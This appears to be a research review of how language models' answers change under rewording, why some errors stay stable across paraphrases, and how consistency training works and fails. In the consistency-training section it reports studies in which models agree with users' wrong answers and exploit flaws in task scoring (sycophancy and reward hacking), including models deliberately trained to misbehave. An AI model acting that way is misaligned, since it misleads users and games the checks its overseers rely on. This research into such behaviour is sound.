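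A model's opinions can also look consistent under almost any rewording because it answers "Yes" to nearly everything. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore calculated κ, which corrects for chance agreement, between the answers to the original questions and the answers to the paraphrases. It was 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5's raw consistency was also high. Flips on opinion questions measure how steady a model's opinions are, and a test of error detection should leave these questions out because there is no error to detect.

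### Answers that change when nothing else does

Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding so that random sampling could not cause flips. But the same prompt can still produce different outputs under settings that should be deterministic, as *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this at temperature 0. When the input was repeated exactly, about 24 percent of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct, compared with 57 percent when the input changed slightly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 9 and 27 percent. Any difference in the text counted, so these percentages overstate how often the answer itself changed.

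Small models often change their answers when the same question is repeated with random sampling. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each question in a multiple-choice test ten times and counted an answer as consistent if it appeared at least nine times. At a low temperature of 0.3, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were consistent on 53 to 79 percent of questions, while three with 50 to 80 billion were consistent on 96 to 99 percent. At a temperature of 1, the lowest figure among the small models was 11 percent.

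To tell whether wording matters, a tester therefore has to measure how often the answer changes without any rewording. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) gives a method that needs two runs of each version. Let w be the share of pairs of answers from the same version that agree, and c the share of pairs from different versions that agree. The effect of changing the version is w − c, averaged over many questions.

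Suppose both runs of the original question give "Mercury" and both runs of a paraphrase give "Venus". Here w is 1 and c is 0, so the difference is 1. If the paraphrase instead gives "Mercury" once and "Venus" once, w and c are both 0.5 and the difference is 0. A tester who ran each version only once could see a changed answer in either case.

This correction can be large. *Same Agent, Different Answers* applied it to a system that looks up documents before answering, and varied the document collection instead of the wording. On Natural Questions, answers based on different collections agreed 78.9 percent of the time and w − c was about 10 percentage points, so repeated runs with the same collection must have agreed only about 89 percent of the time. Roughly half of the disagreements between collections would therefore have occurred even if the collection had stayed the same.

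Two studies of rewording found more changed answers than repetition alone would explain. In Maiti and Chowdhury's test, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same category in all three runs of the base prompt for 97.7 percent of items, so any two runs differed on at most 2.3 percent. The base prompt and a paraphrase gave different categories for about 5 to 6 percent. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) ran each of 50 shopping prompts 30 times on four model setups and found that recommendations were less reproducible across rewordings than across repeated runs of the same prompt.

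An answer can change even when the same prompt is rerun, so a tester measuring the effect of wording has to subtract the rerun rate from the rate of changes after rewording. Changes that aren't due to wording can still be useful warnings, because an answer with a small margin over the alternatives changes easily for any reason, and resampling an unchanged prompt also predicts errors. A tester who only wants to find doubtful answers can therefore count every change.

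## Which errors survive every rewording?

A stable error is a wrong answer that a model gives under every prompt variant tried, so sensitivity to rewording gives no warning of it. Whether an error counts as stable depends on the test, since a fifth paraphrase may change an answer that the first four did not. Some studies still count an error as stable if a few variants get a different answer. Others never reword the question and only check whether the error recurs when they sample the same prompt again.

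### Where stable errors come from

A model can learn a falsehood so well that it repeats it however the question is phrased. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, attribute such errors to myths, biases, flawed sources and outdated information in the training data. When asked who was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently chooses Rosa Parks. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier, but far more web pages tell Parks's story. The same model consistently answers that magnesium in oral polio vaccine fights infection, when it actually stabilises the vaccine. Health writing often links magnesium supplements to immunity, which may explain the mistake. The researchers based these explanations on web searches rather than the training data, so the explanations are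 plausible guesses.

Outdated facts cause errors that survive every rewording. A model whose training data ends before an election may name the previous president however it is asked who the current one is. Training can also make a model consistently give a wrong answer that it used to give only some of the time.

Systematic misreading also causes errors that survive rewording. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studies documents that give a familiar word a special meaning. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report anyone who uses the Trademarks without permission. The question is whether this duty covers another company's confusingly similar name that is not in the exhibit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answers wrongly when it sees only the clause and correctly when it also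 sees the definition. Paraphrasing the question would not supply that definition.

Wu and Xiao also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 44 percent of questions about redefined common words incorrectly, compared with 25 percent for made-up words and 15 percent for words in their usual sense. Redefined common words caused more errors than made-up words even though they were more familiar, which suggests that the model fell back on their usual meanings. Of its 229 wrong answers on the full set of 761 questions, 93 (41 percent) recurred in all ten random samples.

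### Similar accuracy, different errors

Ganesh and colleagues measured how many errors are stable in 16 open models from six families, using eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated pairwise agreement between the answers to different prompt variants and treated the answer as stable if agreement was at least 0.8. With 20 variants, at most two answers can differ from the majority. They then classified each question as stably right, stably wrong or prompt-dependent. The prompt-dependent group includes questions the model got right under the standard prompt, because another prompt could have produced a different answer.

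The variants differed between benchmarks. For Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, the researchers put the options in 20 orders. For TruthfulQA, they kept the question the same and reordered the six solved examples before it in 50 ways. For Wiki-FACTOR, where a model picks the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, a program generated ten paraphrases.

On Med-HALT, reordering the answer options hardly changed accuracy but often changed individual answers. The standard deviation of accuracy across option orders was below half a percentage point for seven of the 16 models, yet ten of the 16 gave more than one answer to over half the questions. Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had almost the same average accuracy, at 34.8 and 34.6 percent, but the first changed its answer on 61 percent of questions and the second on only 31 percent. Reordering the options would therefore cast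 doubt on about twice as many of Llama-2-13B-Chat's answers.

On TruthfulQA, most errors were stable. The published averages give a minimum share. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 39 percent of the time and changed its answer on 17 percent of questions. Even if all its right answers came from questions on which it never changed, it must have given the same wrong answer under all 50 variants on the remaining 44 percent of questions, which is 72 percent of its wrong answers. The same calculation gives at least 67 percent for each of the 16 models.

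These figures probably overstate how many errors would survive a real rewording, because reordering the examples doesn't change the question. TruthfulQA is also an extreme case, since its questions tend to elicit misconceptions.

### What do detection scores detect?

If most errors are stable, a score based on a model's uncertainty may separate stable answers from unstable ones but not right answers from wrong ones. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with four common scores. The first measures how improbable the chosen option is under the model, and the second measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the options. The third compares the model's internal representations of the question with and without the answer. The fourth is the probability that the model replies "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

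For each model, the researchers averaged each score separately over right and wrong answers. This gave 16 pairs of averages per score, and they used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the differences within pairs centred on zero. They then repeated the test to compare stable answers with prompt-dependent ones. The table shows how many of the four scores differed significantly (p below 0.05).

| Benchmark | Right and wrong answers | Stable and prompt-dependent answers |
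|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that these techniques detect consistency, not correctness. The TruthfulQA results fit that conclusion well, but on the other two benchmarks most scores also differed between right and wrong answers. A p-value shows how reliably a difference appears across models, not how large it is. The researchers acknowledge that averaging over thousands of answers can hide how well a score ranks individual ones. None of the four scores measures agreement across prompt variants. The newest models tested date from 2024, and the models chose among fixed options instead of writing answers.

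Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) report the AUROC figures missing from this test in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as stable if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's deterministic answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for unstable errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for stable ones. The low range for stable errors follows almost from the definition, since semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between samples.

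Other methods also did worse on stable errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's AUROC was 0.92 for unstable errors and 0.79 for stable ones. Stable errors therefore resemble right answers in the model's internal activity as well as in its replies, though not completely.

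### Is a stable error a hallucination?

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, use "hallucination" only for answers that change when the prompt is reworded, whereas most researchers use it for any false statement that a model makes up. They classify a wrong answer that stays the same as a bias or a gap in knowledge. The distinction matters in practice because making a model more consistent may fix hallucinations in this narrower sense but cannot supply a missing fact.

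Ganesh and colleagues instead call both kinds hallucinations and distinguish them by the harm they do. Prompt-dependent errors confuse users and let someone choose the wording that gives the answer they want, while stable errors spread misinformation. The narrower definition could also mislead the public, because a company could truthfully report fewer hallucinations while its model gave just as many false answers.

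Flouro and Chadwick support their view with a compression experiment. They removed parameters from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, in several stages, and after each stage trained the remaining model to match a larger model's probabilities. At the best stage, with 32 percent of the parameters removed, the average share of paraphrases that received the majority answer had risen from 23.8 to 55.9 percent.

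The paper gives no accuracy figures, so readers can't tell whether the answers became more correct. It reports that the compressed model became better at predicting text, but that is a different skill. One of its examples shows how stability can rise without accuracy. Asked for the largest planet, the original model answered Jupiter, Neptune or Saturn, depending on the wording. The compressed model replied "the largest planet is the sun" to six of ten paraphrases.

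The gain in stability was also uneven. In a separate test, the share rose only from 30 to 32 percent on 50 mathematics problems and fell from 44 to 23 percent on 50 factual questions. Flouro and Chadwick, who work for the company that develops the compression method, advise against using stability as a training goal without also measuring accuracy.

### How many errors are stable in current models?

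More than half of the errors that two recent models made on finance questions persisted across variants of those questions. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions in their original form and in three variants at a time, made by rewording, reordering options, translating and other changes. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60 percent had an agreement score of at least 0.8.

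Zhang and colleagues report that 78 percent of these high-agreement errors were identical across all variants. The difference between these and the rest, which they treat as less complete failures, probably comes from how they compared written answers. The 942 identical errors match the number of high-agreement errors on multiple-choice questions, and the other 271 match the number on questions that require a written calculation. On the multiple-choice questions, 942 of 1,687 wrong answers, or 56 percent, were the same in all four versions.

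Disagreement was still a useful sign of error in this experiment. The original answer was wrong on 34 percent of the items with low agreement and 6 percent of those with high agreement. But high-agreement items made up 90 percent of the total, so they contained most of the errors.

In Faghih and colleagues' TruthfulQA results, GPT-4.1 failed 14 percent of questions in every wording, which is about 59 percent of those it failed in the original wording. These figures are upper limits on the share of errors that are stable under paraphrasing alone, because the model may have given different wrong answers to the same question. Reordering the options alone also leaves many errors in place. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that, across twelve models, 12 to 27 percent of 1,700 questions received the same wrong answer in all eight orders.

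*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) used resampling to test DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra samples. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight and repeated two every time. The combined share is 6 of 17, or 35 percent, but with so few errors the true share could easily be anywhere from about 17 to 59 percent. The researchers never reworded the questions, so a paraphrase might have changed some of the six.

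In this study, the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than agreement did (AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79), so it may catch some errors that repetition misses. But for the misread words that Wu and Xiao studied, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

Errors that survive resampling can still depend on the prompt. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that 53 graduate students collected with their own prompts, sampling each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, when at least 80 percent of the samples agreed, GPT-4.1's majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28 percent of the questions for every student who tried them, though on average only two or three students tried each one. When Ding shuffled the answer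 options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56 percent of them. Some of the agreement among samples therefore came from a preference for certain option positions, which reordering would have exposed.

### Does the stable share grow as models improve?

Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on fairly simple trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but the number of stable errors held steady or rose slightly, so stable errors made up a larger share of the total.

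*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error on each question into a consistent part, which pulls it towards the same wrong answer every time, and a random part, which varies between samples. On easy MMLU questions, the consistent part made up more of the error in larger Qwen3 models, but on the hardest questions its share stayed level or fell as model size increased, although that trend was noisy. Errors were also less consistent on questions that took longer to reason through, in Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini.

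The two results are compatible. A large model that fails an easy question has probably learned something false, whereas a long calculation can go wrong in many places. Rewording and resampling may therefore become less useful for checking simple facts but stay useful for hard problems. All these models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so it is uncertain whether the pattern continues.

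### What can catch a stable error?

Fixing a stable error requires information that the model does not already have. In Wu and Xiao's test, giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the source's definition of a word raised its accuracy from 70 to 97 percent, correcting 209 answers and introducing six errors. When the model wrote its own explanation without seeing the source, accuracy rose only to 71 percent, because the explanation corrected 86 answers but introduced 79 errors. On real contracts, the right definition fixed only about half of the errors. A search system also has to find the definition first, and in Wu and Xiao's experiments the passages retrieved from contracts included it only 29 to 44 percent of the time.

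Ganesh and colleagues added a Wikipedia search to their models, which made more answers consistently right. It also turned many stable errors into prompt-dependent ones, because different paraphrases retrieved different documents. In one case, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had nearly always chosen a passage saying that a bar owner retired in 1992, when the right year was 1989. Only some paraphrases retrieved a document with the right year, and agreement fell from 0.82 to 0.45. The researchers count this as a new source of inconsistency, but it makes errors easier to detect, since an answer that used to look reliable now varies with the wording.

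Tools can help when part of an answer can be checked mechanically. For example, a program can redo the arithmetic in a financial calculation independently of the model. But if the model took the wrong figure from the table, the program will not catch the error, because it checks only the arithmetic.

A second model can help catch stable errors only if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the errors of older models. Only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's stable errors were also consistent errors for Llama-3.1-70B. To take advantage of this, they had a second model read the first one's answer and trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity. For Qwen2.5-7B's stable errors on science questions, the AUROC was 0.83 using that model's own activity and 0.88 with Llama-3.1-70B's activity added. The method requires access to the models' internals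 and a training set of answers already marked right or wrong.

Newer models often fail on the same questions. In Wu and Xiao's synthetic test, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed 78 percent of the questions that GPT-6 Astra failed, compared with the 29 percent expected if their errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. These figures are not directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' 9.6 percent, because they include errors that were not stable and errors where the two models gave different wrong answers. Some overlap is also inevitable when certain questions are hard for every model.

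*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of questions about images, found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 percent when the researchers shuffled the pairing of questions. Shared difficulty does not explain this agreement, but plausible wrong options, common training data and mistakes in the answer key could all contribute.

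A weaker but less similar model may therefore give a better second opinion than another leading one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two replies. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as two of Google's Gemini models did. Six leading judges together provided as much evidence as 1.9 judges with unrelated errors, and adding five open models raised this to 3.8.

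When every model gives the same answer and it is marked wrong, the answer key may be at fault. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science problems on which a whole panel was unanimous and marked wrong. In two, the panel was right and the grader had failed to recognise the format. The other four were real errors that came from shared conventions, such as reporting the heat of a reaction per mole. The question may also be at fault, as in Med-HALT, which includes questions about pictures that the models never receive. Checking by hand can change the results considerably. When Meyer and colleagues reviewed every apparent error in their trivia test, seven of the answers turned out to be correct.

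## How can a model be trained on its own answers to ignore wording?

If a language model answers "Mercury" to three wordings of a question and "Venus" to a fourth, a developer can train it to answer "Mercury" to the fourth as well, without knowing which answer is right. Methods that do this differ mainly in the answer they use as a target. Swarm distillation uses the average over several templates, bias-augmented training uses the answer to a plain version of the prompt, and Flip-Flop Consistency uses the majority answer. Because all these targets come from the model itself, the methods do not directly correct errors that the model makes under every wording.

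### Pulling templates towards their average

*Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced swarm distillation, which needs questions and several templates for each task, but no checked answers. For film reviews, one template might ask whether a sentence is positive or negative and another whether it is good or bad. The program treats "positive" and "good" as the same label.

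At each training step, the program picks a question and two templates, i and j. It computes the model's probabilities for the possible answers under template i, written q, and holds them fixed. It then updates the model so that its probabilities under template j, written p, move closer to q. The loss is

L = −Σ q(y) log p(y),

summed over the possible answers y. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 under the first template and 0.4 under the second. The loss is 0.88, and it would fall to 0.33 if the second probability rose to 0.9. On another step the templates may swap roles, and training then pulls the first probability down towards 0.4.

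Over many training steps, the model's answer probabilities under each template move towards the average across all templates. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) proves this by showing that matching each template in turn affects the model in the same way as matching their average. If three templates give the right answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the target is 0.6. Training then raises the probability of the right answer for the third template but lowers it for the first two.

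A model can also satisfy this loss by giving the same label to every question. Elazar and colleagues had trained for agreement before, but alongside a loss based on known facts, which discourages such a collapse. Zhou and colleagues had no checked answers, so they took two precautions. They trained only a small set of added parameters, a technique known as LoRA, and left the original model unchanged. They also chose when to stop by monitoring Fleiss' kappa,

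κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the agreement between templates and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each template drew labels at random at their overall frequencies. With two equally common labels, Pₑ is 0.5, so an agreement of 0.80 gives a κ of 0.6. If the model drifts until it uses one label 90 percent of the time, Pₑ rises to 0.82. An agreement of 0.85 then gives a κ of only 0.17, even though agreement has risen.

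Zhou and colleagues tested the method on T0-3B, a model with three billion parameters, using 11 datasets with 4 to 15 templates each. They averaged the model's probabilities over the templates to get one answer per question. Accuracy rose on nine datasets. The largest gain, from 64.6 to 75.2 percent, was on RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But they had tuned the training settings on RTE, which may have raised its result.

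Accuracy fell most on WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to. It dropped from 69.2 to 58.3 percent while κ rose from 0.26 to 0.46, so the model became more consistent but less accurate. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the rule for when to stop training, because a version saved earlier in training did better than the untrained model, but identifying that version required an answer key. On ANLI R1, a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy instead rose from 34.6 to 38.4 percent while κ fell from 0.22 to 0.15.

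Some of the improvement had little to do with agreement between templates. As a control, Zhou and colleagues trained each template on its own predictions instead of another template's. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the control raised accuracy from 27.8 to 32.5 percent, compared with 34.2 percent for swarm distillation. Swarm distillation beat the control on nine of the 11 datasets.

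The method did worse on open-ended instructions. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applied it to three sizes of Llama-2-chat and tested each instruction in eleven wordings. Each model's score was its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's replies, as estimated by GPT-4 Turbo itself. For the largest model, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 15.6 to 14.8 points, but the average win rate also fell, from 29.2 to 26.4 percent. The two smaller models also varied slightly less across wordings and scored slightly lower on average. The researchers suspect that the models overfitted to their own replies, which may have been poorer than the original training data.

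### Answering as if the cue were absent

Averaging gives every template equal weight. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one prompt as the teacher. It pairs this clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds a cue the model should ignore. To reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, the cue is the user's preference for a wrong option. An added opinion is not a paraphrase, but it leaves the right answer unchanged.

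Bias-augmented consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues take from earlier work, trains a model on its own answers. The model first answers the clean prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning then teaches it to produce the same text in reply to the wrapped prompt. The answers come from the model as it was before this training, so the target stays fixed.

Activation consistency training, their own method, compares internal states instead. It minimises the average of

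‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over the model's layers and the tokens that the two prompts share at their ends. Here h is the internal state of the model in training and h₀ is the state of the original model, which stays fixed. The loss does not involve the reply at all. Training on every token made the model behave erratically, which is why the researchers used only the shared ending.

Before training, the researchers tested whether matching internal states would help. They copied the states from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed the wrapped prompt. This raised the share of cases in which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49 to 86 percent. Activation consistency training raised it to only 64 percent, a gain less than half as large.

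Both methods reduced sycophancy in models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash without lowering accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. They seem to work differently inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, bias-augmented training made the answers to the two prompts match, even though the model's internal states for those prompts moved further apart.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If the model's clean answer is wrong, bias-augmented training teaches it to repeat the mistake whether or not the user has expressed an opinion. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore details that matter.

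*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows what can happen when the assumption fails. Africa and Mani first trained open models to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven consistency methods, including the two that Irpan and colleagues tested. In the sycophancy test, a user proposes a wrong greatest common divisor and asks whether it is right. Activation consistency training made the models endorse wrong answers 18.8 percentage points more often on average, and bias-augmented training 10.0 points more often. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as training targets were often sycophantic too.

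The same two methods cut reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, by 55.2 and 48.5 points. Africa and Mani suggest that the results differed because the sycophantic replies followed a rigid pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacking took many forms. If they are right, training for consistency tends to remove varied faults and reinforce uniform ones.

But consistency may explain only part of the benefit. In a control, Africa and Mani trained models on a single reply to each prompt, without comparing or selecting replies. This reduced reward hacking in 70 percent of runs and left sycophancy almost unchanged. As with Zhou and colleagues' control, part of the benefit came from training a model on its own text.

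### Following the majority

Hejabi and colleagues designed Flip-Flop Consistency to keep swarm distillation's gain in agreement without the loss in performance that Cao and colleagues had found. Both are among the methods that *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* describes as using a model's predictions on some paraphrases as labels for others. Flip-Flop Consistency trains the model toward the majority answer.

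The method takes an unlabelled question, V templates and a fixed set of possible answers. For each template v and answer c, it computes LL(v, c), the answer's average log probability per token. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The highest-scoring answer is the template's vote.

If one answer wins more than half of the votes, it becomes the pseudo-label, c*. If none does, the question contributes nothing to training. The first part of the loss is a cross-entropy,

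L₁ = (λ/V) Σ −log p(c* | v),

summed over all the templates. It raises the probability of the majority answer everywhere, including under templates that already chose it.

The second part distinguishes confident templates from the rest. For each template that voted for c*, the margin is LL(v, c*) minus the score of the best other answer. The templates with the largest margins, up to a set number k, form a confident group T. All the others form a group S, which can include templates that voted with the majority but only narrowly. The loss for S is

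L₂ = (w/|S|) Σ KL(qₛ ‖ q̄),

where qₛ is the model's distribution under a template in S and q̄ is the average distribution over T. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The weight w grows as S falls further behind T in the probability it gives to c*:

w = f₁ + (f₂ − f₁) σ(Δ/t).

Here Δ is the average LL of c* in T minus its average in S, the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and f₁, f₂ and t are settings.

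A third, smaller term, L₃, brings the confident templates closer together. It is β times their Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL from each template's distribution to the group's mean. If every template gives the same answer and the typical margin is large enough, all of them belong to T and L₂ drops out.

Suppose a yes-or-no question has five templates, and "yes" and "no" are single tokens that share all the probability.

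| Template | Probability of "yes" | Vote | Margin for "yes" | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 2.20 | T |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes | 1.39 | T |
| 3 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.85 | T |
| 4 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.41 | S |
| 5 | 0.3 | No | – | S |

"Yes" gets four of the five votes and becomes the pseudo-label. Hejabi and colleagues used these settings for StoryCloze, one of their datasets: λ = 1, k = 3, f₁ = 0.01, f₂ = 0.10, t = 2 and β = 0.05.

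- The cross-entropy L₁ is the average of −log 0.9, −log 0.8, −log 0.7, −log 0.6 and −log 0.3, which is 0.480.
- The average probability of "yes" in T is 0.8. The divergence from it is 0.105 for template 4 and 0.583 for template 5, with a mean of 0.344. Δ is 0.63, so w is 0.062 and L₂ is 0.021.
- The divergence within T is 0.022, so L₃ is 0.001.

The total is 0.502, and more than 95 percent of it is cross-entropy. Training raises the probability of "yes" under all five templates, most strongly under template 5. If the right answer is "no", the calculation is the same, so training still pushes most strongly toward "yes" under template 5, the only template that had produced the right answer.

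### Results on 11 datasets

Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on the same 11 datasets that Zhou and colleagues used, with two instruction-tuned models of three billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured pairwise agreement and F1. F1 for a label combines the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct with the share of the label's true cases that the model finds. They averaged F1 over all labels on some datasets and computed it for a single label on others.

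The table gives agreement and mean F1 across templates, both out of 100, before and after training. The second column gives the F1 of the untrained Qwen model's majority answers, which shows how good the pseudo-labels were at the start.

| Dataset | Majority answers, F1 (Qwen) | F1, Qwen | Agreement, Qwen | F1, Llama | Agreement, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 | 66.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 | 52.3 → 78.9 | 32.3 → 36.4 | 48.1 → 73.5 |
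| ANLI R2 | 69.3 | 32.3 → 39.6 | 52.8 → 67.6 | 29.4 → 31.5 | 46.8 → 54.4 |
| ANLI R3 | 59.3 | 31.0 → 35.8 | 52.8 → 68.7 | 29.0 → 31.4 | 45.1 → 65.7 |
| CB | 35.8 | 31.7 → 31.8 | 46.7 → 50.3 | 25.0 → 25.2 | 40.0 → 54.4 |
| RTE | 83.1 | 77.9 → 81.6 | 85.1 → 93.4 | 69.4 → 68.8 | 77.5 → 75.8 |
| COPA | 92.8 | 81.7 → 90.8 | 81.5 → 90.7 | 68.2 → 84.4 | 77.6 → 85.1 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 35.4 → 70.3 | 50.9 → 77.0 | 24.2 → 39.6 | 52.3 → 59.2 |
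| StoryCloze | 89.2 | 85.4 → 96.3 | 85.2 → 97.3 | 65.0 → 94.2 | 80.7 → 96.1 |
| WSC | 38.7 | 42.4 → 41.7 | 74.3 → 75.2 | 44.7 → 54.6 | 52.3 → 88.8 |
| WinoGrande | 57.6 | 54.4 → 65.0 | 68.9 → 77.3 | 52.2 → 66.8 | 80.9 → 98.9 |
| WiC | 1.2 | 11.5 → 10.0 | 85.0 → 87.0 | 35.4 → 29.8 | 59.5 → 65.1 |

For Qwen, agreement rose by 11.6 points on average and mean F1 by 8.9, while the standard deviation of F1 across templates fell by 3.3 points. For Llama, agreement rose by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0. Swarm distillation, which Hejabi and colleagues also ran on Qwen, raised F1 by only 1.4 points and slightly lowered agreement.

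Most of the gain came from the cross-entropy on the majority answer. Used alone on Qwen, it raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. Pulling the other templates towards the confident ones therefore added about half a point to F1 and nothing to agreement.

Hejabi and colleagues found a majority answer for 93.9 percent of the questions they checked, but these pseudo-labels were often wrong, with an average F1 of 59.5. Better majority answers did not always bring larger gains. Qwen improved most on HellaSwag, where its F1 nearly doubled to 70.3 even though the original majority answers scored only 37.8. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but that probably does not explain so wide a gap. Training may have helped the model use the templates or compare long answers, as well as copy the majority.

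### More agreement, worse answers

The clearest failure was on WiC, where the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For Llama, agreement rose from 59.5 to 65.1 while F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. For Qwen, agreement rose by 2 points and F1 fell by 1.5. A tester without an answer key would have seen only the rise in agreement.

Qwen's majority answers on WiC had an F1 of 1.2, even though a majority existed for 99.6 percent of the questions. If F1 counts only the answer "same meaning", a model that always answers "different" scores zero, even on a test where that is right half the time. The score therefore suggests that Qwen answered "different" to almost every question, not that nearly all its answers were wrong. Its agreement of 85 before training would then mostly reflect this habit of giving the same answer. For the same reason, the fall in Llama's F1 does not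 show how many more questions it got wrong.

Other results were mixed. On WSC, F1 fell slightly for Qwen but rose by almost 10 points for Llama. On RTE, Llama's F1 and agreement both fell slightly. The test sets for CB, WSC and COPA have only 56, 95 and 100 questions, so small changes there may be due to chance.

The loss uses no checked answers, but Hejabi and colleagues did use them to choose which version of each model to keep. They saved several versions during training and kept the one with the highest F1 on a separate set of questions. They also chose the settings separately for each dataset. They note that F1 drops when the majority answer differs from the right one, so choosing by F1 can pick a version saved before much damage occurs. A developer without an answer key couldn't choose this way and might get worse results.

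Hejabi and colleagues did not test the models' calibration or their ability to decline to answer when unsure. Training could change both, because the cross-entropy loss raises the probability of the majority answer whether it is right or wrong, even on questions where every template already gives the same wrong answer.

### Other datasets and held-out formats

Training on one dataset also helped on others. Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on each of eight datasets and tested it on the ten it had not trained on, which gave 80 pairs of training and test datasets. F1 rose in 74 pairs and agreement in 64, with average gains of 7.6 points in F1 and 7.5 in agreement. They did not train on CB, WSC or WiC because the method had done poorly on those datasets, so these averages are somewhat favourable.

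The average F1 gain on other datasets was close to the 8.9 points from training on the dataset itself. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a general improvement, such as better handling of how these templates present a task, rather than from correcting particular answers. The gain still depended on the training data. Training on COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, raised F1 on other datasets by 11.8 points, while training on HellaSwag raised it by only 2.8.

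In a separate test, Hejabi and colleagues held out some templates from training. For the three ANLI datasets, they tested on five of the 15 templates and trained on five or all ten of the others. For RTE, they trained on five templates and tested on the other five. F1 and agreement on the held-out templates generally rose with the number of training templates, and the spread in F1 narrowed.

ANLI R3 was an exception, where results declined slightly with ten templates and improved with 15. The full set has only 15 templates, so the model had by then trained on the test formats too, and the improvement is not evidence of generalization. All the templates came from one public collection, so this is a fairly mild test of unfamiliar wording.

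Hejabi and colleagues also checked whether Qwen had become stable by no longer distinguishing between answers. They compared its internal states just before it answered. On ten of the 11 datasets, the states for different templates of the same question became more similar. On RTE and the three ANLI datasets, the states for questions with the same right answer also became more similar. The average distance between states for questions with different right answers rose from 0.028 to 0.032 on RTE, but by only about 0.001 on the ANLI datasets. On these four datasets, at least, the model had not become stable by treating all answers as the same.

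### Should consistency be a training goal?

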